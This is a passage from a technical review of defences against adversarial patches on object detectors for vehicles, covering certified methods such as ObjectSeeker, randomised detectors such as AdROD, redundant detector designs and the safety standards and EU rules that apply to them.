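To certify an object, a test program checks, for every permitted patch position, whether some mask covers the patch and yields a box with L greater than a chosen threshold T. It needs no attacked images, because an attacked image and its clean original are identical once the same mask covers the whole patch.

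If an object in a test image is certified, the output contains a box of the right class that covers more than a fraction T of the object, wherever among the specified positions an attacker places a single patch of the specified size and shape. The guarantee holds for any pattern on the patch, even if the attacker knows the whole system. Xiang and colleagues set T to 0 in their main results, so a box that covers any part of the object is enough.

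The guarantee does not limit the size of the box. If the patch makes the detector report a car that fills the entire original image, this base box deletes all the correct boxes. The guarantee still holds because the box covers 100 percent of the real car, but its IoU with the car is only 0.125, and it is too large to show where the car is. A variant of ObjectSeeker guarantees an IoU above 0.5, though only for patches well away from the object. With the detector YOLOR, it certified 48.3 percent of objects in Pascal VOC and 37.8 percent in COCO.

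### Certified recall

Certified recall is the share of all real objects in a data set that have the guarantee. Xiang and colleagues measured it for a square patch covering 1 percent of the image, with confidence thresholds at which the detector finds 80 percent of objects in clean images (60 percent for COCO). They distinguish three kinds of position. A distant patch is more than 10 percent of the image's width and height away from the object, an overlapping patch covers at least one pixel of the object's box, and a close patch is anywhere in between. The table gives AP on clean images at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

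| Data set and detector | Clean AP, undefended | Clean AP, ObjectSeeker | Certified, distant patch (%) | Certified, close patch (%) | Certified, overlapping patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOR | 0.943 | 0.929 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| VOC, Swin | 0.939 | 0.926 | 68.0 | 55.2 | 22.5 |
| COCO, YOLOR | 0.703 | 0.693 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| COCO, Swin | 0.696 | 0.689 | 34.9 | 24.8 | 11.7 |
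| KITTI, YOLOR | 0.932 | 0.929 | 82.3 | 48.9 | 10.3 |
| KITTI, Swin | 0.895 | 0.894 | 68.8 | 43.7 | 10.5 |

Clean accuracy falls only slightly, by at most 0.014. The guarantee is weakest against patches that overlap the object, such as a sticker on a stop sign or a printed shirt on a pedestrian, and this is where road users need it most. On KITTI, the only driving data set of the three, about nine in ten objects have no guarantee against such a patch.

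Part of this weakness is unavoidable. In COCO, 47.2 percent of objects are smaller than the patch, so an attacker could cover many of them completely. Requiring more than a minimal overlap also lowers certified recall. Averaged over all values of the overlap threshold T from 0 to 1, it falls for YOLOR on VOC from 58.9 to 34.5 percent for distant patches and from 18.0 to about 4 percent for overlapping ones.

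ObjectSeeker is still a large advance on DetectorGuard, an earlier certified defence that raises an alarm instead of recovering the object. On KITTI with YOLOR, DetectorGuard certified 24.2 percent of objects against distant patches and 0.7 percent against overlapping ones, and it did not guarantee that the predicted class was correct.

Certified recall is a lower limit, so an object without a certificate may still be hard to hide. When Zheng and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker on YOLOv3 against one actual patch, AP for people rose from 0.322 without a defence to 0.692. The clean-up method PAD reached 0.866 in the same test, but it has no proven guarantee against patches designed to defeat it.

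### Invented objects, second patches and running time

ObjectSeeker gives no guarantee against invented objects. Its voter follows the affirmative rule, so an attacker has up to 121 chances to create a false box. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking each reported box with a classifier, but this check would have no provable guarantee. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) certifies precision as well as recall, which limits false reports, but it applies to classifiers that list what an image contains without locating it.

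A second patch can also invalidate the guarantee, because a mask that covers one may leave the other visible. Xiang and colleagues tested pairs of masks against two patches of half the usual size. On 200 VOC images, certified recall was 51.7 percent for distant patches, 24.6 percent for close ones and 5.1 percent for overlapping ones. These figures are not full guarantees, because the researchers checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions.

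Zheng and colleagues report that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of patches, and they give no result for ObjectSeeker with three patches. *DisPatch* found that its performance fell significantly on photographs of people, most of which contained several patches. A group of pedestrians in printed shirts would present the same problem.

Running time is a further obstacle. With only 10 lines in each direction, which requires 41 detector runs, ObjectSeeker took 771 milliseconds per image on one graphics processor. If time grows in proportion to the number of runs, the default setting would take about 2.3 seconds. The runs are independent, so eight processors cut the time for 10 lines to 117 milliseconds. Halving the image's width and height reduced it to 40 milliseconds, or 25 images per second, with almost no loss of certified recall. Reducing the image further lowered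 certified recall from 58 to 41 percent.

### Median smoothing: random noise instead of masks

Masks do not help against a perturbation of the whole image, because every visible part contains some of it. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents median smoothing, a certified defence against such perturbations. It adds different random noise to each of 2,000 copies of the image, removes most of the noise with another network, runs the detector on each copy and takes the median of every box coordinate.

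The guarantee limits the perturbation's total size ε, the root of the summed squared pixel changes. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. After any attack smaller than ε, the median still lies between these two percentiles of the results for the clean image:

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

Chiang and colleagues use ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If these are 98 and 104 pixels for the left edge of a car, no permitted attack can move the reported edge outside that range. The researchers calculate such limits for all four edges and certify the box if even the worst combination has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box and the class is the same at both limits. Because the system estimates the percentiles from a sample, each limit holds with 99.999 percent confidence.

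The median makes sense only if it is taken over boxes for the same object, but each noisy copy may produce a list of boxes with a different length and order. Chiang and colleagues therefore group boxes by class and image region, then sort them by position. With YOLOv3 on COCO, this raised certified AP, the AP guaranteed under attack, from 0.012 to 0.042. Clean AP was 0.320, compared with 0.487 for the detector alone. Certified AP accounts for the largest number of boxes any permitted perturbation could produce, so unlike certified recall, it includes invented objects.

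Chiang and colleagues' own attack reduced recall by only 1.1 percent, which they take as a sign that the proven limit is far too pessimistic. But the attack may have been weak, since it estimated each gradient from only five noisy copies.

The permitted perturbation is tiny. A total of 0.36, spread evenly over an image of 416 by 416 pixels, changes each colour value by about an eighth of one brightness level. Changing every value by 8 levels, a common strength in attack tests, gives a total of about 23, more than 60 times the limit. A patch also far exceeds the limit. The guarantee therefore covers neither printed patches nor most of the digital attacks that researchers test, although the method needs about 16 times as many detector runs as ObjectSeeker.

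### Certified detection on demand

*ARES* (2025) reduces the average computation needed for certified detection by normally running in a fast mode with little protection and switching to a slower, certifiably robust detector only when it detects an attack. It processed up to 8.9 times as many frames per second as its baseline. Its scheduler also guarantees that tasks finish on time, and the share of randomly generated task sets for which it could guarantee this rose by 40.8 to 62.9 percent. AdROD, from Wu and colleagues, has a similar on-demand mode, which starts when a tracked object moves implausibly.

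The saving weakens the guarantee, because the proof applies only in the certified mode. If an attacker hides a pedestrian without setting off the alarm, the system keeps using the unprotected detector. The whole system therefore has a guarantee only if the alarm has one. DetectorGuard could in principle provide such an alarm with about twice the computation of an ordinary detector, but its certified recall of 0.7 percent for overlapping patches on KITTI would then limit the whole system's guarantee.

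Formal verification analyses the network's calculations directly, without masks or noise, but *LipSSD* (2026) notes that it does not yet work for large detectors. As an example of the current scale, a benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses a much reduced version of YOLOv2 on images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The task is to determine whether at least one box still identifies the object after a small perturbation. *LipSSD* limits how strongly a detector's output can react to changes in the image, but tests the result with attacks rather than certifying it.

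### What a robustness certificate does not certify

On the road, ObjectSeeker runs the same masks and merging rules as in testing, but it cannot certify that it has correctly detected the pedestrian ahead. Its certification program needs a specified patch and the true boxes, which exist only in labelled test data. Engineers can use certified recall to estimate how often the guarantee would hold in similar scenes, but the proof covers only the test images.

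Some methods for classifiers issue certificates during operation, but these can mislead. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that such a certificate shows only that small changes to the image would not alter the prediction. The prediction may still be wrong, and the image may already contain an attack. A classifier that gives the same answer for every image would receive a certificate every time. Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can show attackers where to search. *MRCert* (2026) addresses part of this problem for image classifiers by measuring how often the system both recovers the correct label of a patched image and certifies it.

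The software that issues certificates can also contain errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) argues that proofs on paper are not enough for high-assurance uses, partly because rounding in computer arithmetic can make a certificate false. It presents a certifier whose code has been formally proved correct, but for simple image classifiers rather than object detectors.

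A product's safety certificate has to cover far more than robustness to one kind of attack. Even if ObjectSeeker certified every object in KITTI, the car could still miss a pedestrian in fog, lose its camera, receive detections too late or brake for a fake object created by an attacker. Assessors of a complete vehicle have to consider these failures and how the vehicle responds to them.

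## Detectors that change at random: AdROD

ObjectSeeker runs one fixed detector, which an attacker can copy and study at leisure. AdROD, by Wu and colleagues, instead generates up to ten new detectors from random numbers for each camera frame, gives each one a differently scrambled version of the frame and merges their results. This approach, which security engineers call a moving target defence, combines model diversity with input diversity.

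The generator is a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. *Sardino* (2022) used one to protect image classifiers, and *Dynamic Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did the same for detectors that find cars with lidar. AdROD's direct forerunner, described in *Parameterized Stochastic Ensemble Defense for Object Detection* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), detected a stop sign carrying an adversarial patch in 92 percent of indoor frames and 98 percent of outdoor ones.

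### Weights made from noise

A standard hypernetwork produces every weight of the detector, which makes it enormous. For YOLO-small, AdROD's main base detector, it needs 635 million parameters, 88 times as many as the detector itself. AdROD instead keeps the trained weights and generates only a correction. If a layer's weights form a matrix Θ with b rows and a columns, the new weights are

Θ′ = Θ + BA

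Here B has b rows and r columns, and A has r rows and a columns. The rank, r, is 4. For a layer with 256 rows and 256 columns, the generator outputs 2 × 4 × 256 = 2,048 numbers instead of 65,536. This shrinks the whole generator to about 10 million parameters, or 1.6 percent of the standard size. A rank of 1 made the detectors much less accurate. Higher ranks gave less protection against attacks, and a rank of 64 also made training unstable.

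Noise alone doesn't guarantee varied detectors, because the generator could learn to ignore it. The training loss therefore includes a penalty for similarity:

L = mean of Dₖ + β × mean of γₙ²

Dₖ is the ordinary detection error of the k-th generated detector. γₙ is the absolute correlation between two generated detectors' weights in layer n, averaged over all pairs of detectors. It is 0 when the weights are uncorrelated and 1 when they are identical. Training uses only clean images, so it doesn't require guessing which attacks will come.

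Increasing the constant β up to about 2.5 made attacks less successful, but accuracy fell sharply. One reason may be that γₙ compares all the weights, including the shared Θ, so two detectors count as different only if their weights move far from values that worked well. Correlation is also an indirect measure, since networks with very different weights can still fail on the same patch.

### Scrambled pixels

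AdROD scrambles each detector's input image using the same noise that determines the detector's weights, so the generator can learn to fit each detector to its own scrambled images. AdROD divides the image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and rearranges the 16 values in every block in the same way, with a different order for each colour. This breaks up the fine pattern of a patch but leaves larger shapes, such as the outline of a stop sign, mostly intact.

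Wu and colleagues tested the two measures with SysAdv, a patch that hides stop signs. They count an attack as successful in a frame if the system misses the sign, misclassifies it or places its box badly. The last four rows use ten generated detectors and keep every object that any of them reports:

| System | Attack success (%) | Clean mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Base detector | 72.8 | 0.562 |
| Base detector on scrambled images | 83.4 | 0.132 |
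| Generated detectors, neither measure | 70.5 | 0.562 |
| With the similarity penalty only | 61.3 | 0.544 |
| With scrambling only | 49.8 | 0.476 |
| With both | 19.5 | 0.424 |

Scrambling is harmful unless the detector has been trained for it. The two measures also reinforce each other. If each cut the attack's success rate by the same proportion in combination as it does alone, the rate would be about 43 percent, more than twice the measured 19.5 percent.

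### Disagreement over hidden objects

Accuracy falls to 0.424 partly because each of the ten detectors adds its own false boxes. Raising the confidence threshold would remove many of these, but it would also remove detections of attacked signs, which get low confidence too.

AdROD separates the two by looking at objectness, YOLO's score for whether a box contains any object. A patch rarely suppresses all the generated detectors equally, so their scores for a hidden sign vary widely, whereas their scores for an ordinary false box tend to be similar. Suppose four detectors give these scores:

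| Box | Objectness scores | Highest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stop sign | 0.05, 0.45, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.031 |
| False box on a billboard | 0.40, 0.45, 0.42, 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.00035 |

No threshold on the highest score can separate these boxes, but their variances differ by a factor of about 90. The continuous mode, AdROD-I, keeps all boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5. It keeps a box with lower confidence only if it is among the ten candidate positions with the highest variance. It then adds the base detector's results on the unscrambled image. These steps raise mAP on clean images from 0.424 to 0.541, while attack success stays at 19.5 percent.

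The quota of ten may be a weakness. A detector usually proposes several boxes around one object, and each synthetic test frame contained only one attacked object. Several patches in one street, or a decoy designed to provoke disagreement, could use up the quota before the system reaches the object that matters.

### Continuous and triggered protection

On an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a computer for vehicles and robots, the base detector processes 66.9 frames per second, while AdROD-I, with ten generated detectors, processes 5.4. AdROD-I takes about 13 times the base detector's computing time, compared with 97 times for ObjectSeeker in the same tests.

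The triggered mode, AdROD-II, normally runs only the base detector and a tracker that predicts where each object will appear next. An object that drives away shrinks gradually, and one that leaves the picture slides past its edge. If a tracked object instead vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames, AdROD-II generates detectors one at a time until it recovers the object. It accepts only detections that match a vanished object, so it adds few false ones. If recovery keeps failing, AdROD-II issues a warning and switches the extra detectors off.

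Without an attack, this mode uses only 3 percent more computing time than the base detector and runs at 68.7 frames per second, a figure apparently measured separately from the 66.9. Under attack it averages 13.9 frames per second, which meets a deadline of 100 milliseconds per frame. But if it needs all ten detectors, a frame takes about 190 milliseconds, no less than in the continuous mode. A designer who must guarantee the deadline, as the scheduler in *ARES* does, can therefore allow only four or five detectors.

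The trigger also needs an earlier detection. SysAdv worked from about 12 metres in the outdoor test, so if a patched sign first comes into view around a bend at 10 metres, there may be no existing track whose loss would set off the trigger. Wu and colleagues suggest running the extra detectors periodically as a fallback.

### Ten patches and six other defences

Wu and colleagues compared AdROD-I with five defences that assume no knowledge of the particular attack, and with a detector trained on stop signs carrying patches. The attackers here know the base detector but ignore the defence. The table gives attack success in percent, with clean mAP in the last row:

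| Target and patch | No defence | JPEG | LGS | SAC | Jedi | ObjectSeeker | Trained on patched stop signs | AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, RP2 | 70.1 | 68.2 | 49.0 | 70.1 | 67.8 | 60.2 | 15.3 | 18.0 |
| Stop sign, FTE | 85.1 | 80.8 | 64.4 | 85.1 | 78.9 | 75.9 | 18.7 | 21.8 |
| Stop sign, SysAdv | 72.8 | 75.1 | 52.1 | 72.8 | 65.5 | 65.1 | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| Stop sign, smooth SysAdv | 37.5 | 36.0 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 48.3 | 28.7 | 9.3 | 15.3 |
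| Person, rectangle | 68.5 | 67.4 | 56.3 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 52.4 | 67.6 | 17.2 |
| Person, square | 58.7 | 56.7 | 29.8 | 12.4 | 33.2 | 33.6 | 64.6 | 8.8 |
| Traffic light, flush | 44.3 | 42.4 | 16.7 | 5.7 | 26.1 | 29.0 | 23.4 | 9.6 |
| Traffic light, wide | 72.9 | 76.5 | 35.1 | 13.1 | 54.7 | 51.2 | 48.3 | 20.2 |
| Car, fixed position | 91.3 | 89.5 | 64.8 | 64.4 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 61.4 | 24.7 |
| Car, free position | 86.8 | 88.1 | 66.7 | 53.4 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 50.4 | 28.8 |
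| Clean mAP | 0.562 | 0.537 | 0.472 | 0.558 | – | 0.557 | 0.539 | 0.541 |

AdROD-I is the best or second best in every row. Training on patched stop signs works slightly better than AdROD-I for stop signs but barely improves the detection of people. SAC beats AdROD-I on traffic lights but does nothing for stop signs. AdROD still fails on more than a quarter of the frames in the hardest case.

The method also works with Faster R-CNN as the base detector. With two to four generated detectors, AdROD-I cut the success rate of the outdoor SysAdv attack from 63.5 percent to about 9 percent, while clean mAP fell from 0.252 to about 0.222. Against semi-transparent patterns covering a whole stop sign, AdROD outperformed the other defences up to an opacity of 0.3. Above that, none of them worked well.

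### Attackers who know everything but the noise

In the adaptive tests, the attacker may know everything about the system except the random numbers it will draw. The attacker generates two or ten substitute detectors and optimises one SysAdv patch against the base detector and all the substitutes. The same kind of averaging defeated random resizing.

| Attacker's knowledge beyond the base detector | Substitutes | Success, no defence (%) | Success, AdROD-I (%) |
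|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 72.8 | 19.5 |
| Previously generated weights | 2 | 62.5 | 24.1 |
| Previously generated weights | 10 | 32.6 | 18.4 |
| The generator | 2 | 62.1 | 25.7 |
| The generator | 10 | 22.2 | 15.3 |
| Both | 2 | 62.8 | 24.5 |
| Both | 10 | 23.4 | 16.9 |

Knowing about the defence raises an attacker's success rate by at most about six percentage points. Wu and colleagues conclude that AdROD is robust to such attackers, because a single patch can hardly hide a sign from many different detectors.

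The attack also seems to have worked poorly. Ten substitutes should represent AdROD's ten detectors better than two do, yet their patches seldom fooled even the undefended detector. An attacker with more computing time or a better optimisation method might do considerably better, so 25.7 percent, the best result of these attacks, is not an upper limit. A second attack also tried to make the substitutes' objectness scores agree, so that the hidden sign would not stand out. It did worse than the first, apparently because the two aims conflicted. Both attacks targeted the continuous mode, and neither tried to fill the quota of uncertain boxes.

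Knowing more did help the attacker in the lidar experiments by Xu and colleagues. An attack that uses a laser to make the detector report a car that isn't there succeeded 4 percent of the time when the attacker knew only the original detector, 17 percent with one old generated detector and 24 percent with the generator. The comparison that best isolates the value of randomness is between fixed and freshly generated detectors. The most successful of three attacks worked 56 percent of the time against a fixed set of four separately trained detectors, all known to the attacker, and 24 percent of the time against four freshly generated ones.

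The protection probably came from the attacker not knowing the exact weights, since greater diversity does not explain this difference. On clean scenes, two generated detectors shared 43 percent of their combined missed cars on average, more than the 36 percent shared by two separately trained ones.

### Patches outdoors and simulated stops

When Wu and colleagues drove outdoors towards a stop sign with an adversarial patch, the attack succeeded in an average of 2.5 percent of frames against AdROD-I and 5.8 percent against AdROD-II.

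AdROD did much worse in a security challenge in which another party drove the vehicle and recorded the video with a wide-angle camera, which made the sign smaller in the picture. One patch succeeded in 76 percent of frames without a defence, 31 percent with AdROD-I and 34 percent with AdROD-II. The other succeeded in 72, 22 and 34 percent, respectively. These rates appear to come from samples of only 29 and 32 frames, so they are imprecise, but they show how much protection can vary with the camera and the scene.

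A car can stop for a sign without detecting it in every frame. In a driving simulator, Wu and colleagues made the car brake after it detected the stop sign in three frames within a short time, at least two of them consecutive. At 20 frames per second and speeds of 20 to 40 kilometres per hour, AdROD-I never missed a stop. AdROD-II rarely missed one, and only at 40 kilometres per hour, where the car had less time to establish a track before the patch took effect. The undefended car missed more stops as speed rose.

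Changing detectors may make consecutive misses less likely, a benefit that the miss rate per frame doesn't measure. A patch that fools a fixed detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next, but AdROD draws new detectors for each frame. If misses were independent and occurred in 25.7 percent of frames, five in a row would happen about once in 900 attempts. Real misses aren't fully independent, because the patch looks almost the same from one frame to the next.

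The simulator normally ran faster than AdROD-I can on the Xavier. In a separate test with perception slowed to between 5 and 10 frames per second, AdROD-I still missed no stops at 40 kilometres per hour, while AdROD-II missed more than before.

### Invented objects

AdROD's threat model covers only attacks on real objects, and its merging rules make it hard to cover others. The base detector's boxes stay in the output unless a generated detector finds an object of another class in the same place with higher confidence. A patch that makes the base detector report a nonexistent pedestrian therefore succeeds even if all ten generated detectors detect nothing there.

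Xu and colleagues made the opposite choice and required a car to appear in the results of at least half of the generated detectors. The original detector only refines the position of the car's box. As is usual with consensus voting, requiring more detectors to agree made attacks that invent cars less successful and attacks that hide them more successful.

### Testing a detector that changes every frame

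AdROD-I processes 5.4 frames per second and creates ten new detectors for each frame, which adds up to 54 detectors per second, or about 194,000 per hour. No test program can examine each one before use. Engineers would instead have to test the generator by sampling many detectors and measuring how their accuracy varies. If one detector in a million were seriously defective, a car would encounter a defective one about every five hours. To show with 95 percent confidence that defects are rarer than that, engineers would have to test about three million detectors without finding a defective one.

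The merging rules reduce the problem because they keep most of the base detector's results. Engineers can test the base detector in the ordinary way and then concentrate on what the generated detectors might add or relabel. However, precision on clean images fell from 0.666 to 0.646 and recall from 0.515 to 0.508, so the additions did some harm.

Random behaviour also makes accidents harder to investigate, but a car could record the noise for each frame so that engineers could later rebuild the exact detectors. Another option would be to approve a fixed list of several thousand noise vectors in advance and draw only from it. Engineers could then test every detector, but an attacker who obtained the list could optimise a patch against exactly those detectors. In either case, the random numbers must be unpredictable, because they are the only secret the defence depends on.

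### Rotating among prepared models

Dynamic heterogeneous redundancy (DHR) changes which channels run without generating new ones. It keeps a stock of differently built components for the same task, runs several at once and replaces any that disagree with the majority. In principle, engineers can test each component separately before use.

In 2023, Li, Liu and colleagues tried this on an automated minibus. It had three driver-assistance units, one using radar and a camera, one using cameras and one using lidar, plus a camera-based spare. When a laser made the lidar unit report a nonexistent obstacle, the other two units outvoted it and the system replaced it. Even when all three agree, the system periodically replaces one in case they are all wrong, much as Wen and colleagues restart channels that appear healthy.

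The test succeeded because the attack could reach only one type of sensor. Li and colleagues cite a study of operating systems to argue that the probability of two units sharing a flaw is below one in 10,000 if they have different chips, operating systems and applications. That figure is weak evidence about neural networks that learned the same task. Their simulation results for three channels also conflict. Availability is 0.9997 when a disturbance occurs every ten seconds but 0.977 when one occurs every minute, although less frequent disturbances should be easier to withstand.

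Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing dynamic heterogeneous redundancy to empower deep learning safety and security*, tested the idea on object detection. They compared three YOLOv3 detectors trained to differ from one another with three trained normally. They attacked both sets with perturbations made on an unrelated YOLOv3 model, which reduced that model's mAP almost to zero.

| Image collection | Training of the three detectors | Clean mAP | mAP under attack |
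|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | normal | 0.598 | 0.508 |
| Pascal VOC | for diversity | 0.600 | 0.565 |
| COCO | normal | 0.605 | 0.288 |
| COCO | for diversity | 0.578 | 0.446 |

On COCO, diversity training recovered about half of the accuracy lost to the attack, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.027. These results concern only diversity. The three detectors did not rotate, and the attacker knew none of them. Zhang and colleagues also used such a system in a hacking competition and report that it resisted the attacks, but the contestants had access to only one of its models.

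In one of their photographs, a printed patch made using one detector hid a person from that detector and a second one, but a third still found the person. Under Li and colleagues' rule, the two fooled detectors form the majority, so the system would replace the only correct detector with the spare. If the spare also finds the person, the detectors disagree again and the system replaces one of the fooled ones. If the patch fools the spare too, all three miss the person, and nothing changes until the next periodic replacement.

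## What safety standards ask of redundant detectors

A redundant detector needs more than good experimental results before it can go on the road. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, offers a way to argue that a pedestrian detector made of two or three diverse neural networks is fit for the highest automotive integrity level, but only if the networks are sufficiently independent. The standard covers only faults. Other standards deal with networks that work as built but still miss a pedestrian, and with adversarial patches that someone puts up deliberately.

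### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

ISO 26262 assigns hazards an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, based on how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how hard it is for people to avoid the harm. In the grading table in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), a hazard gets level D only if it has the worst rating on all three. A driverless car's failure to detect pedestrians in city traffic could plausibly be level D, because nobody on board can take over. If a driver can usually intervene, the level drops to C.

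ISO 26262 allows engineers to split a safety requirement between independent elements, which is called ASIL decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can be split into two at level B, or into one at C and one at A. It can also stay at D in one element while the other follows only ordinary quality management. The split into two Bs is attractive for neural networks because many methods for ASIL D software assume that engineers can trace each part of a program to a requirement, which they cannot do with learned weights.

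Some obligations stay at ASIL D after the split. The whole system must still meet the ASIL D target for random hardware failures, fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). Engineers must integrate and test the combined system at ASIL D. The voter normally stays at that level because every channel depends on it.

Each element must also be able to meet the original requirement alone, and whether it can depends on the merging rule. If the requirement is to brake for every pedestrian in the car's path, two channels satisfy this condition only under the affirmative rule, where either can trigger the brakes. They need the unanimous rule, where both must agree to brake, if the requirement is never to brake hard without cause. A carmaker usually has both requirements, and two channels with a single merging rule cannot provide redundancy for both.

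A majority vote of three channels can meet both requirements, but at least two channels must be correct. The simple split into elements that are each sufficient alone therefore does not fit, and the carmaker has to argue that any two of the three are enough.

### Shared training data and dependent failures

To justify the split, engineers carry out a dependent failure analysis. They look for common-cause failures and for cascading failures, in which a fault in one element makes another fail. The standard treats two copies of the same software as generally too dependent for a lower level. Different networks avoid exact duplication but may still have much in common:

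| Shared by both channels | How both can fail together | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Glare, dirt or an altered scene reaches both | A second type of sensor |
| Processor or power supply | One breakdown stops both | Separate hardware |
| Training images and labels | Both lack the same cases or learn the same labelling mistakes | Separately collected and labelled data |
| Pretrained backbone | Both depend on the same visual features | Different backbones and pretraining data |
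| Code that resizes the image | One programming error distorts both inputs | Separate code |

Training data is the hardest of these to separate. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) recommends that redundant learned components use different models, different training data and different development teams, or else different kinds of input. Each component should also detect its own faults and stop its output safely. Even then, the original integrity level may determine which measures each component needs against design faults. If so, diversity would not give the carmaker the reduction from level D to level B that made the split attractive.

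A second network bought from another company may still have learned from the same data as the first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, notes that different vendors' models typically share public training data. It proposes measuring a coincident-failure ratio, which is 1 when failures are independent and higher when they are correlated. The corresponding figure was about 6 for Wen and colleagues' traffic-sign classifiers, which learned from the same images. ISO 26262 sets no numerical limit for "sufficient" independence, so the carmaker and its assessor have to judge whether such a figure is acceptable.

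Training the models on separate data may not be enough either. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found correlated errors between image classifiers even when their training data and architectures differed, much as Knight and Leveson found with independently written programs. Adding a training loss term that penalises joint failures lowered the correlation to 0.07 on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, among the images on which the networks were least certain. Giving the networks different views of the same object reduced correlation more, which supports using different inputs as well as different models.

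### Faults, weak performance and deliberate patches

ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken but its specification is inadequate or its performance insufficient. For example, a network trained on few images of wheelchair users might fail to detect one. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such mistakes, then improve the system or restrict where it may drive. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats and the faults covered by ISO 26262.

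ISO/PAS 8800 applies both kinds of analysis to AI. Its scope covers unsafe vehicle behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements" (ISO, 2024). The scope does not mention deliberate attacks, but *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems*, a trade article from Automotive IQ, reports that the document also stresses protection against malicious attacks. The document includes examples of architectural measures. ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026.

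| Why the car misses the pedestrian | Main standard | What a second, different network adds |
|---|---|---|
| A bit flips in one processor | ISO 26262 | A correct result, if it runs on separate hardware |
| A programming error distorts the image | ISO 26262 | Protection only if it does not use the same code |
| The network works as built but has learned too little about wheelchair users | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Little, if it learned from the same images |
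| Someone puts up an adversarial patch | ISO/SAE 21434 | Protection only if the patch does not transfer |

ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles, is the standard that most closely covers an adversarial patch placed deliberately. Under it, engineers describe possible attacks, rate their feasibility and potential harm, and decide how to treat the risk. A patch could rate as highly feasible, because an attacker with a published method needs little more than a printer and doesn't have to touch the car. But the standard contains no test or pass mark for adversarial images, so the carmaker has to choose which attacks to test and how often they can be allowed to succeed.

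The same weakness in a detector can fall under either of two standards, depending on intent. ISO 21448 covers graffiti that confuses the detector by accident, but ISO/SAE 21434 applies if someone designed the pattern to confuse it. A carmaker that assigns the two standards to separate teams could easily test its redundant detectors against bad weather and random faults but never against a patch designed to fool all of them.

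### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It covers technical redundancy separately from attacks, in the part on errors and faults, and only as an option. According to a summary by Securiti, a data security company, providers may achieve robustness through backups and fail-safe plans.

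Article 15 covers adversarial examples in its part on cybersecurity. Providers must, "where appropriate", take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A redundant detector could be one of these measures, but Article 15 contains no presumption that it works. A provider that had tested its channels only against random faults would have evidence for meeting the robustness requirement, but not the requirement on attacks.

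Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not define an "appropriate level" of robustness or cybersecurity. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and hope to inform the technical standards meant to make them workable. The EU postponed the obligations partly because such standards were delayed. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

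Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not directly bind a car's pedestrian detector, because the EU's vehicle approval laws are listed in Section B of Annex I. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Article 15 is not one of them. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Until then, carmakers must follow the existing approval rules, including UN Regulation No. 155, which requires them to manage cybersecurity risks.

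A driverless forklift's pedestrian detector is in a similar position, because the Omnibus moved machinery to Section B. The Commission must write the requirements for high-risk AI into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

Aviation uses development assurance levels, from A, the most demanding, to E, and designers can lower the level of independent, dissimilar parts much as in ASIL decomposition. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious about neural networks. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA anticipates restrictions on learned components at the two highest levels and advises against lowering the level of items inside such a component. Under that advice, two dissimilar networks within one component would not qualify for a lower level.

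### Diverse networks or diverse monitors

Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic about redundant networks. In *On Neural Networks Redundancy and Diversity for Their Use in Safety-Critical Systems*, they argue that deep learning conflicts with safety standards because it is stochastic and depends on training data, and that redundancy and diversity can help to reconcile the two. SAFEXPLAIN's software, from the same research centre, applies this idea.

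The argument for redundancy is stronger for errors caused by random initialisation than for errors caused by gaps in the training data. Two networks that start from different random weights make partly different mistakes, and comparing their outputs can reveal those mistakes. But if neither network's training data included wheelchair users, both may miss one. The carmaker would then need different training data or a different kind of sensor, and evidence that the change had reduced the number of cases where both networks fail.

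Pitale, Abbaspour and Upadhyay (2024), in *Inherent Diverse Redundant Safety Mechanisms for AI-based Software Elements in Automotive Applications*, propose several diverse monitors for one network instead of several networks. The monitors check whether an input resembles the training data:

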